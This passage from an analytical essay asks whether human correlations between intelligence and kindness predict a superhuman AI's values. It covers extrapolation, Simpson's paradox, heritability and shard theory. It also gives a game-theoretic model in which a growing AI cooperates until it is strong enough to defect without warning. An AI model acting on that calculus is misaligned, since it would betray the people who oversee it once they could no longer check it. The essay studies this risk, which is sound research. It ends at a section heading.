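Gross and Fleischman could measure these errors because they had scores for all 913 children. Similarly, an army knows S because all its applicants took the test. To use the formula for superhuman AI, a researcher would need S for a population of minds ranging from ordinary people to superhuman AI, and nobody has measured such a population.

A researcher who made up a value for S could get almost any answer. Suppose intelligence and kindness correlate at .20 in people, and she imagines a population of minds whose intelligence varies ten times as much. The formula gives a correlation of .90, so the most intelligent minds would almost always be among the kindest. A correlation of −.20 in people would become −.90, and the most intelligent minds would almost always be among the least kind.

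These dramatic results depend on assuming that the line continues and that the scatter around it stays the same. Under those assumptions, even a gentle slope outweighs the scatter over a long enough distance. But the researcher is extrapolating, so she needs to find out whether the line continues, and she can't do that with a formula for range restriction, which assumes that it does.

### Extending the line to 20 standard deviations

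In the British studies by Zakharin and Bates, people with higher g scored lower on care and equality, with coefficients close to −.20. If that slope is correct for people, each SD of intelligence goes with a drop of .20 SD in concern for others. Extending it in a straight line, a mind 20 SD above average in intelligence would be 4 SD below average in concern, a level that only about one person in 30,000 falls to.

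Now suppose the line bends upwards slightly, so that the predicted concern is −.20x + .01x², where x is the number of SDs above average intelligence. At 2 SD, which is an IQ of 130, the bend changes the prediction from −.40 to −.36. At 20 SD, it changes the prediction from −4 to 0, which means no drop in concern.

With the 1,320 people in the British studies, the standard error of the curvature is about .02. A curvature of .01 is only about half that, so the data can't distinguish the bent line from the straight one.

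The table gives both predictions at four distances, with 95% margins of error calculated for 1,320 people whose intelligence follows a bell curve.

| SDs above average intelligence | Straight line | Slightly bent line | Margin if the line must be straight | Margin if the line may bend once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.36 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |
| 6.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 | ±0.3 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | −2.0 | −1.0 | ±0.5 | ±3.7 |
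| 20 | −4.0 | 0 | ±1.1 | ±15 |

If we assume a straight line, we can apparently predict concern at 20 SD to within about 1 SD. Allowing a single bend widens the margin to 15 SD in each direction, which includes minds far crueller and far kinder than any person. The data are the same in both cases, so the apparent precision comes from assuming a straight line.

King and Zeng (2006) prove in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the farther a prediction is from the data, the more it depends on which statistical model the researcher chose. Two models can fit the data equally well and still make completely different predictions far outside it.

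A larger sample would be of limited help. With about 300,000 people, the margin for a line with one bend would shrink from 15 SD to about 1 SD, but allowing for a second bend would raise it to more than 11 SD.

Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. A straight line that fits well among people is therefore weak evidence that the relationship is straight everywhere, even if a straight line is the simplest choice. Kindness, measured as a share of an agent's resources, can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so any sloping line has to flatten somewhere. The Finnish data on crime already showed possible bends at the extremes of ability.

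The British results don't justify expecting a superhuman AI to be cruel, nor would a positive slope justify expecting it to be kind. If intelligence and compassion are unrelated in people, a straight line predicts that a superhuman AI would be about as compassionate as the average person, but this prediction also has a margin of error of about 15 SD.

Some human patterns do continue further than people once expected. Greater intelligence is associated with greater achievement even among very able people, although many used to think it made no difference above a certain level. Lubinski and Benbow, in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe more than 2,300 people who were in the top 1% at age 13. Over 25 years later, those who had been in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or a very high income. Earlier studies had missed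 such differences partly because their tests were too easy to separate very able people from each other. This is a good reason not to assume that a pattern stops where the data stop. But psychologists learned this by following very able people for decades, and nobody can yet do the same with superhuman AIs.

### What an IQ of 400 would mean

An intelligence 20 standard deviations (SD) above average would have an IQ of 400, but it isn't clear what that number would mean. An IQ score reflects how someone's test result ranks among people of the same age, whereas height has a unit that applies to people and giraffes alike. Psychologists convert the rank into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so an IQ of 130 means that the person did better than about 98 people in 100.

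By this definition, the most intelligent of eight billion people would be about 6.3 SD above average, with an IQ of about 195. Someone 20 SD above average would have to be the most intelligent of more than 10⁸⁸ people, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An AI that beat everyone alive on every test would rank first among people, however large its lead.

Speed can be compared beyond the human range because kilometres per hour measure both people and cars. If adults sprint at 20 kilometres per hour on average, with an SD of 4, a car going at 100 is 20 SD faster than the average adult. Intelligence has no agreed unit of this kind. Researchers can count how many problems an AI solves or measure how quickly it solves them, but the AI's distance above people would depend on the test. At long division, for example, even a pocket calculator would be many SDs above the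 average person.

Psychologists have trouble measuring the intelligence of the most intelligent people. Lubinski and Benbow report that more than a third of the range of human ability lies within the top 1%. To tell these people apart, psychologists test them at 13 with a test meant for students of 17 or 18, because nearly all of them would score close to the maximum by that age. Some of those with estimated IQs above 160 reach the limits of the test even before they turn 13. The method works because psychologists can compare the children's scores with those of older students. Testers can write harder problems for a superhuman AI, but they have no group of more capable people to compare it with.

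The argument about extrapolation doesn't depend on the number 20 being exact. At 6.3 SD, where the cleverest living person would be, the straight line predicts a drop of 1.3 SD in concern, but the margin of error is already 1.5 SD if the line is allowed to bend once. So even at that level, the data can't show whether concern would be above or below average.

### Differences between people and change within one mind

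Even if researchers knew that the trend continued beyond the human range, it might be the wrong one to use, because it compares different people. When one person becomes more capable, the change can go in the opposite direction.

Suppose a psychologist gives three children a reasoning test at age 10 and again at 20, and rates their kindness out of ten each time. The psychologist records the number of correct answers instead of an IQ, because IQ compares people of the same age and so stays about the same as a child develops normally.

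| | Test score at 10 | Kindness at 10 | Test score at 20 | Kindness at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 20 | 4 | 30 | 3 |
| Grace | 40 | 6 | 50 | 5 |
| Hugo | 60 | 8 | 70 | 7 |

When the psychologist compares the children with each other at either age, ten more correct answers go with one more point of kindness. But between the two ages, each child gained ten correct answers and lost a point of kindness. If Hugo later reached a score of 100, the psychologist would predict a kindness of 10 from the comparison between children, but 4 from Hugo's own history. The pattern could also be reversed, with intelligent people less kind than others but everyone growing kinder as their abilities grew.

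Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but anyone who types faster than usual makes more. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives another example. Children with higher IQs tend to drink more alcohol later in life, but drinking makes people worse at intelligence tests.

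Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tested how much the two kinds of relationship differ. They used six datasets with repeated measurements of the same people. In one, 78 people rated feelings such as anger and enthusiasm four times a day for 30 days. The researchers could correlate two feelings across all the people at one moment, or across all the moments in one person's month.

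The averages from the two methods agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals. However, *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes the average correlations as clearly different. In an example it cites from the same research, people who were more afraid than others also avoided more, but some individuals showed no link between fear and avoidance, and a few were more likely to approach things when they were afraid.

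Moods can change by the hour, while abilities and values usually change over years, so the gap could be larger or smaller for intelligence and kindness than for moods. The study shows that researchers need to measure the gap before they use comparisons between people to predict how one person will change. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* points out that measures of stability across a group don't remove this need.

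Reversals also occur in brain scans. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 children and adolescents who pressed a button to show which way an arrow was pointing, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared. The researchers checked whether participants who were slower on average had more or less activity in each part of the brain, and whether each participant's activity rose or fell on their own slower trials. The two sets of results differed widely, and some had opposite signs. The two analyses didn't use quite the same measure of brain activity, which may explain part of the difference.

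According to Mistry and colleagues, comparisons between people are a safe guide to change within a person only if everyone follows the same statistical pattern and that pattern stays the same over time. An AI becoming superhuman would break the second condition because its abilities would be growing.

### Big rockets and the need for an explanation

Some people take the link between higher IQ and less crime as a hopeful sign about superhuman AI. In an online debate, one participant compared this to judging a rocket's safety by its size. Very large rockets, such as the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon, tend to blow up less often than the smaller ones that start-ups build, but that doesn't mean a hastily built rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V would be safe.

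Another participant replied that the pattern in rockets has an explanation that doesn't apply to minds. Companies spend more on testing big rockets because their explosions cost more. Nobody tests clever people's brains more carefully than other people's, so something else must explain why they behave better. Anyone who thinks that intelligence and goals are unrelated in AI should therefore explain why they seem related in people.

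The reply is right that a correlation needs an explanation, and how far the correlation is likely to extend depends on that explanation. If big rockets are safe because engineers test them thoroughly, a gigantic rocket could be safe too if engineers tested it just as thoroughly. If clever people commit fewer crimes because they can get what they want legally, the pattern would extend to AI only if an AI could get what it wanted without harming anyone. Clever people may also be better at predicting that the police will catch them, but that would deter only an AI that people could still catch and punish. More hopefully, thinking clearly about other people's interests may lead people to care more about those interests, though an AI might need some concern for others to begin with.

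But sceptics can doubt that the pattern will continue without knowing what explains it. Someone who didn't know why big rockets were safer would have even less reason to trust a gigantic one. Besides, it is mainly the correlation between intelligence and crime that needs explaining. The correlation between intelligence and compassion is so close to zero in most samples that there may be nothing to explain.

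### Childhood and history as wider ranges

A defender of the argument from human lives could say that comparisons between adults cover too narrow a range. The gap in ability between a toddler and an adult is huge, and many people who bit other children at two are considerate at thirty. Another advantage of this evidence is that it concerns change within a person.

Including childhood helps because it widens the range of intelligence we can extrapolate from. Similarly, someone who has seen a plant grow from a seedling can predict its height next month better than someone who saw it only this week. But childhood only extends the range downward, so predictions about superhuman AI still have to go beyond the top of it.

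Growth in childhood may not belong on the same scale as differences between adults. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that followed Greek-speaking children between the ages of 4 and 17. A child's g at a given time was only very weakly related to the processes that transform g as the child grows. In one study, which tested children three years in a row, the children who improved across many abilities in the first year were not the same ones who did so in the second. The abilities that drove development also changed with age, from controlling attention in early childhood to complex reasoning in adolescence.

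The paper supplements some of its data with waves of results generated by a model, but the finding about which children improved comes from real tests. That finding suggests that researchers can't add childhood to the bottom of the adult IQ scale and treat the result as a single scale. Childhood still provides some of the best evidence for premise 2, because it includes the largest natural gain in general ability that psychologists can observe in a person.

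Human societies have varied even more widely in power. A modern state can do far more than a band of hunter-gatherers, yet many modern states have abolished slavery and support strangers who are too ill to work. A superhuman AI that consisted of thousands of copies working together might have more in common with a state than with one very clever person.

History doesn't show what happens to kindness in a mind that becomes far more intelligent, because the citizens of a modern state have much the same brains as their distant ancestors. Modern states are more powerful mainly because they have more people, better tools and more accumulated knowledge. Countries also copied the abolition of slavery from each other, so history provides few independent cases. They grew richer and more literate over the same period, which makes it hard to say what made them kinder. And some of the most powerful states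 of the twentieth century murdered millions of people, so power hasn't always gone with kindness.

Even the hopeful parts of this history are poor evidence for value persistence. A twelfth-century bishop who could see Europe today would find that its people had become much more powerful and had abandoned much of what he cared about most, including the punishment of heretics. Most people now regard this as progress, judging by modern values. A developer who wants an AI to keep its present values as it becomes more powerful would, like the bishop, see such a change as a loss.

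## What all human brains have in common

Nearly everyone who takes part in a psychological study has the same kind of brain. If some shared feature of that brain makes intelligent people kind, psychologists who compare people with each other will miss it, because nobody in their samples lacks it. This problem is separate from the limited range of human intelligence, and would arise even with an AI no smarter than an ordinary person.

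### Causes that never vary

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Doctors comparing people with and without lung cancer would find that both groups smoked the same amount, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose's general point was that when everyone is exposed to a necessary cause, comparing individuals shows only who is most susceptible to it.

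He also gave a real example from Scotland, where towns with softer water had no more deaths from heart disease than other towns, because all Scottish water is soft. Across the whole United Kingdom, where the water varies much more, places with softer water had clearly more deaths.

A cause doesn't have to be universal to explain little of the variation in its effect. *Epidemiology in a changing world* compares two periods, with more smokers in the second. Smoking accounted for 82% of lung cancer cases in the first and 89% in the second, but the share of the variation in lung cancer that it explained fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that among British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the differences between individuals in lung cancer deaths, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers. So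 something that explains very little of the variation in kindness could still be what makes kindness possible.

### The equation for a constant factor

The problem becomes exact if we write kindness as the sum of four parts:

kindness = a + b·ability + c·A + d·ability·A

Kindness and ability are measured in standard deviations from the human average. A is 1 for a mind with the shared human architecture and 0 for a mind without it. c is how much kindness the architecture adds at average ability, and d is how much the architecture changes the effect of ability. Only a and b matter in a mind without the architecture, so we would want to know b for a very different AI.

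In any human sample, A is 1 for everyone, and the equation shrinks to:

kindness = (a + c) + (b + d)·ability

Psychologists can measure the sum b + d, but not b or d separately. If they found that each additional SD of ability went with 0.1 SD more kindness, all three rows of this table would fit their data equally well.

| What the architecture does | b | d | Slope in people (b + d) | Slope without the architecture (b) |
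|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference to the effect of ability | .1 | 0 | .1 | .1 |
| Turns ability towards kindness | −.3 | .4 | .1 | −.3 |
| Holds kindness back | .3 | −.2 | .1 | .3 |

In the second row, ability makes a mind less kind unless it has something like human sympathy. In the third, ability makes a mind kinder, but some human trait, such as loyalty to one's own group, counteracts this. Human data give no reason to prefer the pessimistic second row to the optimistic third.

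Even a perfect survey of all eight billion people would leave b as uncertain as before, whereas a larger sample narrowed the margin of error for the curved lines in the last section. To estimate b and d separately, a statistician has to distinguish the effect of ability from the effect of ability multiplied by A, and when A is always 1, these are two identical columns of numbers.

The average level of kindness has the same problem. People might be fairly kind because any mind that learns among others becomes kind (a is high), or only because of the architecture of human brains (c is high).

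Treating A as either wholly present or wholly absent is a simplification, since the architecture has many parts and an AI could have only some of them. But the same difficulty arises for each part that all people share.

### Why evolution makes complicated machinery universal

People can differ genetically in many ways and still have important features of their brains in common. The psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explain how in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes working together. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so if the necessary genes varied from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set.

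*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. Only one individual in a million would have all six, so the genes would bring almost no benefit on average and natural selection wouldn't spread them. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before others can come to depend on it. Members of a species can still differ in small ways, such as how smooth a bird's feathers are, but they share complex machinery such as wings.

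Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes. His readers suggested others. A gene that depends on a second gene can spread when only a fifth of the population has the second, as long as the first does no harm in everyone else. Natural selection can also keep several types in a population if each does best when it is rare, and one reader thought human personality types might persist this way. About 2% of people may be unable to recognise faces, and many hide it so well that scientists took a long time to notice how common it was. Perhaps some people's social instincts differ just as much without anyone noticing.

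These exceptions make the human architecture less uniform than A = 1 implies, but the main argument still holds. It also matters for research on personality, because Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the traits in which people differ genetically are "an unrepresentative subset" of human traits. People differ mostly in quantity, such as by having a slightly stronger or weaker version of a part that everyone has.

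### What heritability measures

Behaviour geneticists study how genes affect people's values. Their main statistic is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) contrasts this with genetic determination, which is about what causes the trait itself. Heritability therefore may not show what the architecture contributes to people's values.

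Genes cause nearly everyone to have five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is very low. People with fewer than five have mostly lost fingers in accidents or had problems in the womb, so the differences come from the environment. By contrast, when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it depended on a person's sex chromosomes, even though no gene builds earrings.

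Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' kindness scores correlated at .50 and fraternal twins' at .30, researchers would double the .20 difference and estimate heritability at 40%. This estimate doesn't include the effects of genes that everyone has, because identical twins, fraternal twins and strangers all share those genes equally.

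If a set of genes gave every healthy baby the ability to care about others, the heritability of having that ability could be near zero. Block gives the extreme case of a million clones of one man, raised in very different homes. Every difference in their IQs would come from the environment, so the heritability of IQ among them would be zero, even though the same genes had built all their brains.

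### Miller's critique of shard theory

Heritability is also central to a dispute about where human values come from. In Turner and Pope's shard theory, values are many influences on decisions that are triggered by context and built up by past reinforcement. The theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and that people learn their values with the help of fairly simple inborn reward circuitry.

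In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that this comes too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. He cites an analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and moral intuitions and concern for others are heritable too. Growing up in the same family usually makes little lasting difference. Miller adds that heritability often rises with age, as it does for intelligence, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up the brain before birth and experience did the rest.

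Turner and Pope replied that they had never denied any of this. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. He saw no reason for reward circuitry to be the same in everyone, and pointed out that breeders could not have tamed foxes unless foxes' inborn rewards varied. A reward system also influences a person throughout life, so its effects can build up. Steven Byrnes made a similar point with the example of a girl called Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appeal to her. If nobody in her sheltered childhood argues for such politics, her genes won't affect her political views until she grows up and meets people who do.

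According to shard theory, genes don't specify complicated values directly. Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes can't connect an emotion to neurons whose location they can't predict. Genes could wire up a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. But people learn the concept of death, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from one brain to the next, so genes can't connect fear to them. A trait such as mathematical talent can be heritable without being built in. Our ancestors had no use for algebra, so evolution is very unlikely to have produced a circuit for it, but genes may affect how well the relevant parts of the brain learn.

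Miller objected that scientists can't explain how genes build a hand either, but that doesn't show that genes can't do it. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, which protects the spiders from death without requiring them to have a concept of it. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to avoid danger and to care more about their own group. He doubted only that it could have done so by hardwiring a particular abstract thought.

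Miller's evidence refutes any theory in which experience alone makes people's values differ. It doesn't show that the values are innate, because small inherited differences in what people find rewarding would produce the same heritability figures. Turner and Pope show that learned values can be heritable, but not that values are mostly learned. Their argument relies partly on the genome holding far too little information to specify every connection in the brain. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a short set of instructions can still build something elaborate.

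Neither side's evidence shows what the shared brain architecture contributes, since every twin in every study has it. One commenter noted a similar problem in studying upbringing. Behaviour geneticists nearly always study people within one culture, so they can't see how that culture affects everyone's values. Similarly, if nearly all the parents in a study hug their children and teach them to share, the study will show little effect of parenting, even if a child who received no affection would turn out very differently.

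The two sides are fairly close on the question that matters for AI, since both accept that people are born with something that makes other people's smiles and suffering matter to them. If so, the same upbringing could produce different values in a mind that started with different rewards, which is a problem for premise 3. But if Turner and Pope are right that the inborn part is fairly simple, developers might one day be able to build something like it into an AI.

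### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a map of every possible mind, on which humans occupy a "tiny little dot", much like Bostrom's tight cluster. Around the dot are minds that might be much cleverer than ours but would still be people in some sense. A larger region contains whatever those minds could grow into, and all other minds lie beyond it. He thinks two AIs could be less alike than a person and a petunia, so asking what "AIs" will want wrongly treats them as one kind of thing.

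His main advice is not to generalise about all minds. Even if we count only minds that a trillion bits could describe, there are up to two to the power of a trillion of them. Each is a chance for a claim that all minds do something to be false, and for a claim that at least one mind does it to be true. This counts equally against saying that every intelligent mind becomes kind and against saying that no mind could be kind without a human brain.

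Like the orthogonality thesis, the map is about which minds are possible, and it gives little evidence about which ones people will build. AI developers don't choose minds at random, and they train language models on text that people wrote.

It is also unclear what distance on the map means. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked where cats would go, and guessed that they belong near humans because they have many of the same brain parts. If distance meant differences in conversation instead, a language model would be much closer to us than a cat. To predict kindness, we would want to measure whether a mind has whatever makes people kind, but nobody knows exactly what that is. The map makes it plausible that A could be 0 for some AIs, but we can't use it to work out A for any particular AI.

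### People and animals with a different architecture

Injury, illness, neglect and evolution have all changed parts of the brain's architecture. These natural experiments are the closest researchers can come to varying that architecture, but none of them comes close to removing it.

Even a small change in A would be informative in principle. With the values in the second row of the table, where b is −.3 and d is .4, people in whom A is .9 would have a slope of .06 instead of .1. To have an even chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to test about 5,000 people of each kind. They would then have to extrapolate from .9 to 0. In practice, the studies are mostly far smaller, and they provide more evidence about whether a part of the architecture matters than about the size of b.

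Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt. People with psychopathy respond less to other people's fear and distress, but they have the same language, senses and most of the same drives as everyone else. Their intelligence is about average. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. More intelligent people scored slightly higher on charm and manipulation but slightly lower on callousness.

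Ordinary intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee concern for others, even in someone with most of the human architecture. But callousness is part of how psychologists diagnose psychopathy, so it's no surprise that people with the diagnosis are callous. It would be more useful to know whether intelligence makes them better or worse. Alfred Heilbrun's *Psychopathy and violent crime* (1979), a study of American prisoners, found that the less intelligent psychopaths were more violent. This is mildly encouraging about the effect of greater intelligence when sympathy is weak, but the more intelligent men may simply have been more careful.

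Brain injuries avoid the circularity, because doctors can see them on a scan. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two young adults who had lost part of the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that helps people plan and weigh consequences. One was run over by a car when she was 15 months old, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, but they lied and stole, and neither showed guilt or responded to punishment. The woman had a baby and paid little attention to its needs.

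People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what is right and wrong. These two patients reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. They seem never to have learned what the adult patients had learned before their injuries. This is close to what critics of premise 3 expect of an AI that lacks part of the architecture. However, there were only two patients, and because researchers hear about people with old brain injuries mainly when something has gone wrong, they might have missed children with the same injury who became considerate adults.

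Severe neglect deprives a child's developing brain of the care it normally receives, without changing the child's genes. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke et al., 2017) reports on 165 children adopted by British families from Romanian orphanages and 52 adopted within Britain, all followed into their twenties. The children who had spent less than six months in an orphanage did about as well as the British adoptees. Many of those who had stayed longer had lasting social difficulties, such as being too familiar with strangers. Those who had stayed longer were also far more likely than the British adoptees to have IQs below 80 at ages 6 and 11, but this difference had disappeared by early adulthood.

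These children's general ability recovered but many of their social difficulties remained, which suggests that ability alone doesn't repair whatever early neglect damages. About a fifth of the children who had stayed longest had no mental health problems at any age. A child who hugs strangers is not unkind, so this study is only indirectly about kindness.

In a more direct test, researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 children living in institutions to foster care or the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured the children's callousness at about age 12 and reported the results in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (2015). Children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than children who never had, and foster care reduced callousness in boys but not in girls. Because the assignment was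 random, the difference among the boys is good evidence that early care affects concern for others. The brain architecture humans share appears to need certain experiences to produce that concern, so even an AI with a copy of it might need something like a childhood.

Brain architecture varies much more between species than between humans. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. An animal could operate a device that brought food within reach of others in its group but gave it none. The best predictor of how often a species did this was how much its members helped look after infants that weren't their own. Marmosets, small monkeys whose whole family carries the babies, gave food far more readily than chimpanzees, which are much cleverer but leave childcare almost entirely to mothers.

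All these species have the basic primate brain, but their social drives differ greatly, and their generosity varied with those drives rather than with their intelligence. This result needs caution because the fifteen species are related, so they aren't independent cases, and because chimpanzees are more helpful in some other experiments, where they hand people objects that are out of reach. Still, it fits the view that in primates a history of shared childcare matters more for kindness than a large brain does.

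### Does cooperation pay any intelligent agent?

A defender of the argument from human lives might reply that kindness can't depend much on the architecture of the human brain, because cooperation has evolved many times in animals that lack it. Ants feed their nestmates, vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, and cleaner wrasse, a small fish, eat parasites off larger fish. If such different creatures all came to cooperate, perhaps cooperation benefits any intelligent social agent, and a superhuman AI would work that out.

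The reply is partly right. Cooperation doesn't require our brain architecture, since an ant's brain has almost nothing in common with a human one. But these animals don't share intelligence either, since an ant has only about 250,000 neurons. They share circumstances in which helping relatives or regular partners led to more surviving offspring.

A standard example from game theory shows why circumstances matter so much. Two agents meet repeatedly, and each gets 3 points per meeting if both cooperate. An agent that cheats gets 5 points that time, but its partner never cooperates again, so the cheater gets only 1 point at each later meeting. If there is always a 90% chance of another meeting, cooperating is worth 30 points on average and cheating is worth 14. If the chance is 20%, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. Cooperating and cheating are worth the same if the chance is 50%.

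This calculation doesn't include intelligence. Intelligence would help an agent work out which situation it was in, so a very intelligent agent with no concern for its partner would cooperate only while cooperating benefited it. The claim that cooperation benefits *any* intelligent social agent is also the kind of claim about all minds that Yudkowsky warns against.

Kindness here means spending resources on weaker agents, including those with nothing to offer in return. Animals can cooperate without being kind in this sense. The cleaner wrasse gets a meal from the fish it cleans, and ants that feed their nestmates will often kill ants from a neighboring colony.

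Parental care is a better example for the defender because it helps the weak. It evolved separately in birds, mammals, some fish and some beetles, so very different nervous systems can produce devoted care for the helpless. However, natural selection favoured this care because the young carried their parents' genes. A superhuman AI would have no such history, although developers could try to reward it for looking after people.

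The traits that evolution favours can also differ from those that are useful to the agent itself. Mothers could not be relied on to calculate how many grandchildren each feed would bring them, so evolution favoured mothers who loved their babies. An AI that could calculate the benefits of cooperation might not need affection. Similarly, flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, all of which flap their wings, but engineers built aeroplanes with fixed wings.

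## How punishment, reputation and similar power keep people kind

People also live in circumstances that reward cooperation. Their neighbours can punish them, gossip about them or refuse to deal with them, and almost nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else for long. A superhuman AI might be strong enough, so to predict its behaviour from ours, we would need to know how kind people would be if others could no longer enforce kindness.

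### Two causes of the same conduct

Suppose Iris and Jack are the treasurers of two village choirs. Iris has internalised a norm against stealing. Jack would like to take the money, but an auditor checks his accounts every month. After ten years neither has stolen anything, and a psychologist who saw only the accounts couldn't tell which of them wanted to. Crime records have a similar weakness, since they contain only crimes that somebody detected.

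Another ten years of accounts wouldn't help, because the auditor would have been there throughout. The brain architecture that people share caused the same difficulty. Researchers can't remove that architecture, but they can send the auditor away and see what happens. Iris and Jack are extreme cases. Most people probably have some of Iris's scruples and some of Jack's caution, so an experiment has to estimate how much each contributes to their behavior.

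### Cooperation between unequal players

The game from the last section, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows why power matters. A player gets R = 3 points per meeting for mutual cooperation, T = 5 for cheating once, and P = 1 per meeting under the permanent retaliation that follows. Delta (δ) is how much a player values a point at the next meeting compared with a point now. It is lower for impatient players and for players who may never meet again.

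Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = .5

Suppose one player becomes strong enough to get 4 points per meeting after cooperation breaks down, perhaps by seizing what the other player produces. The fraction becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2. No δ below 1 can reach that, so the strong player will cheat however much she values the future. Retaliation doesn't deter her because she gets 4 points per meeting from permanent conflict and only 3 from permanent cooperation.

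| Stronger player's points per meeting after a breakdown | δ she needs in order to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | .50 |
| 2 | .67 |
| 2.5 | .80 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 (impossible) |

A player whose power grows gradually may give no warning before she cheats. If her δ is .9 and she cares only about points, she will cooperate at every meeting until she could get about 2.8 points per meeting after cooperation breaks down, and then she will cheat.

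If taking advantage of the other player made Iris feel bad enough to cancel out at least 2 points each time, then unlike Jack, she would not gain by it at any level of power in the table. But she and Jack will make the same choices as long as the players are equally strong and δ is at least .5.

A weaker player can sometimes keep the peace by giving the stronger one a larger share. Cooperation produces 6 points per meeting, and if the stronger player gets 4.5 of them, a δ of .5 is again enough to keep it cooperating. Empires have often spared cities that paid them tribute. This works only while the weak have something the strong want, and a superhuman AI might be able to make anything people could offer it. Even if it couldn't, people would hardly call it kind if they had to give it things in exchange for their safety.

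### Taking punishment away

Real people act on feelings as well as payoffs, so economists have tested what they do when punishment is removed. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens worth money and could keep them or put some into a shared project. Each token put in paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. The group therefore received 1.6 tokens in total, but the student who gave the token got back only 0.4, so a selfish student would put in nothing and still share in what the others gave.

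In ten of the 20 rounds, the students then saw what each member had contributed and could pay to punish each other. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and reduced the other student's earnings for that round by 10%. Ten points cost 30 tokens. Some students stayed with the same three people, while others joined a new group each round. The screen listed the contributions in a random order, so nobody could build a personal reputation. The table shows students' average contribution in the final round, out of 20 tokens.

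| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Of the students who stayed in the same group, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Some of the students who changed groups had punishment first and gave about 12 tokens. Contributions dropped as soon as the researchers removed punishment, and eight rounds later the average was below 2.

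Without punishment, contributions can fall to almost nothing even among people who would cooperate with generous partners, so we can't conclude that nearly all of these students were like Jack. In similar experiments that never allow punishment, people usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and give less as the rounds go on. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, explain that contributions decline because many people want to contribute, but slightly less than others do. If everyone gives 80% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at an average of 10 tokens will be down to about 1 token ten rounds later.

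Students who changed groups paid to punish people even though they would almost certainly never meet them again and had nothing to gain from it. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperative students angry, and they think this anger makes the threat of punishment credible. Human norm enforcement may therefore depend partly on an emotion that most people share. Several equally powerful AIs might not enforce norms on each other if none of them had a similar emotion.

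### Giving when nobody can know

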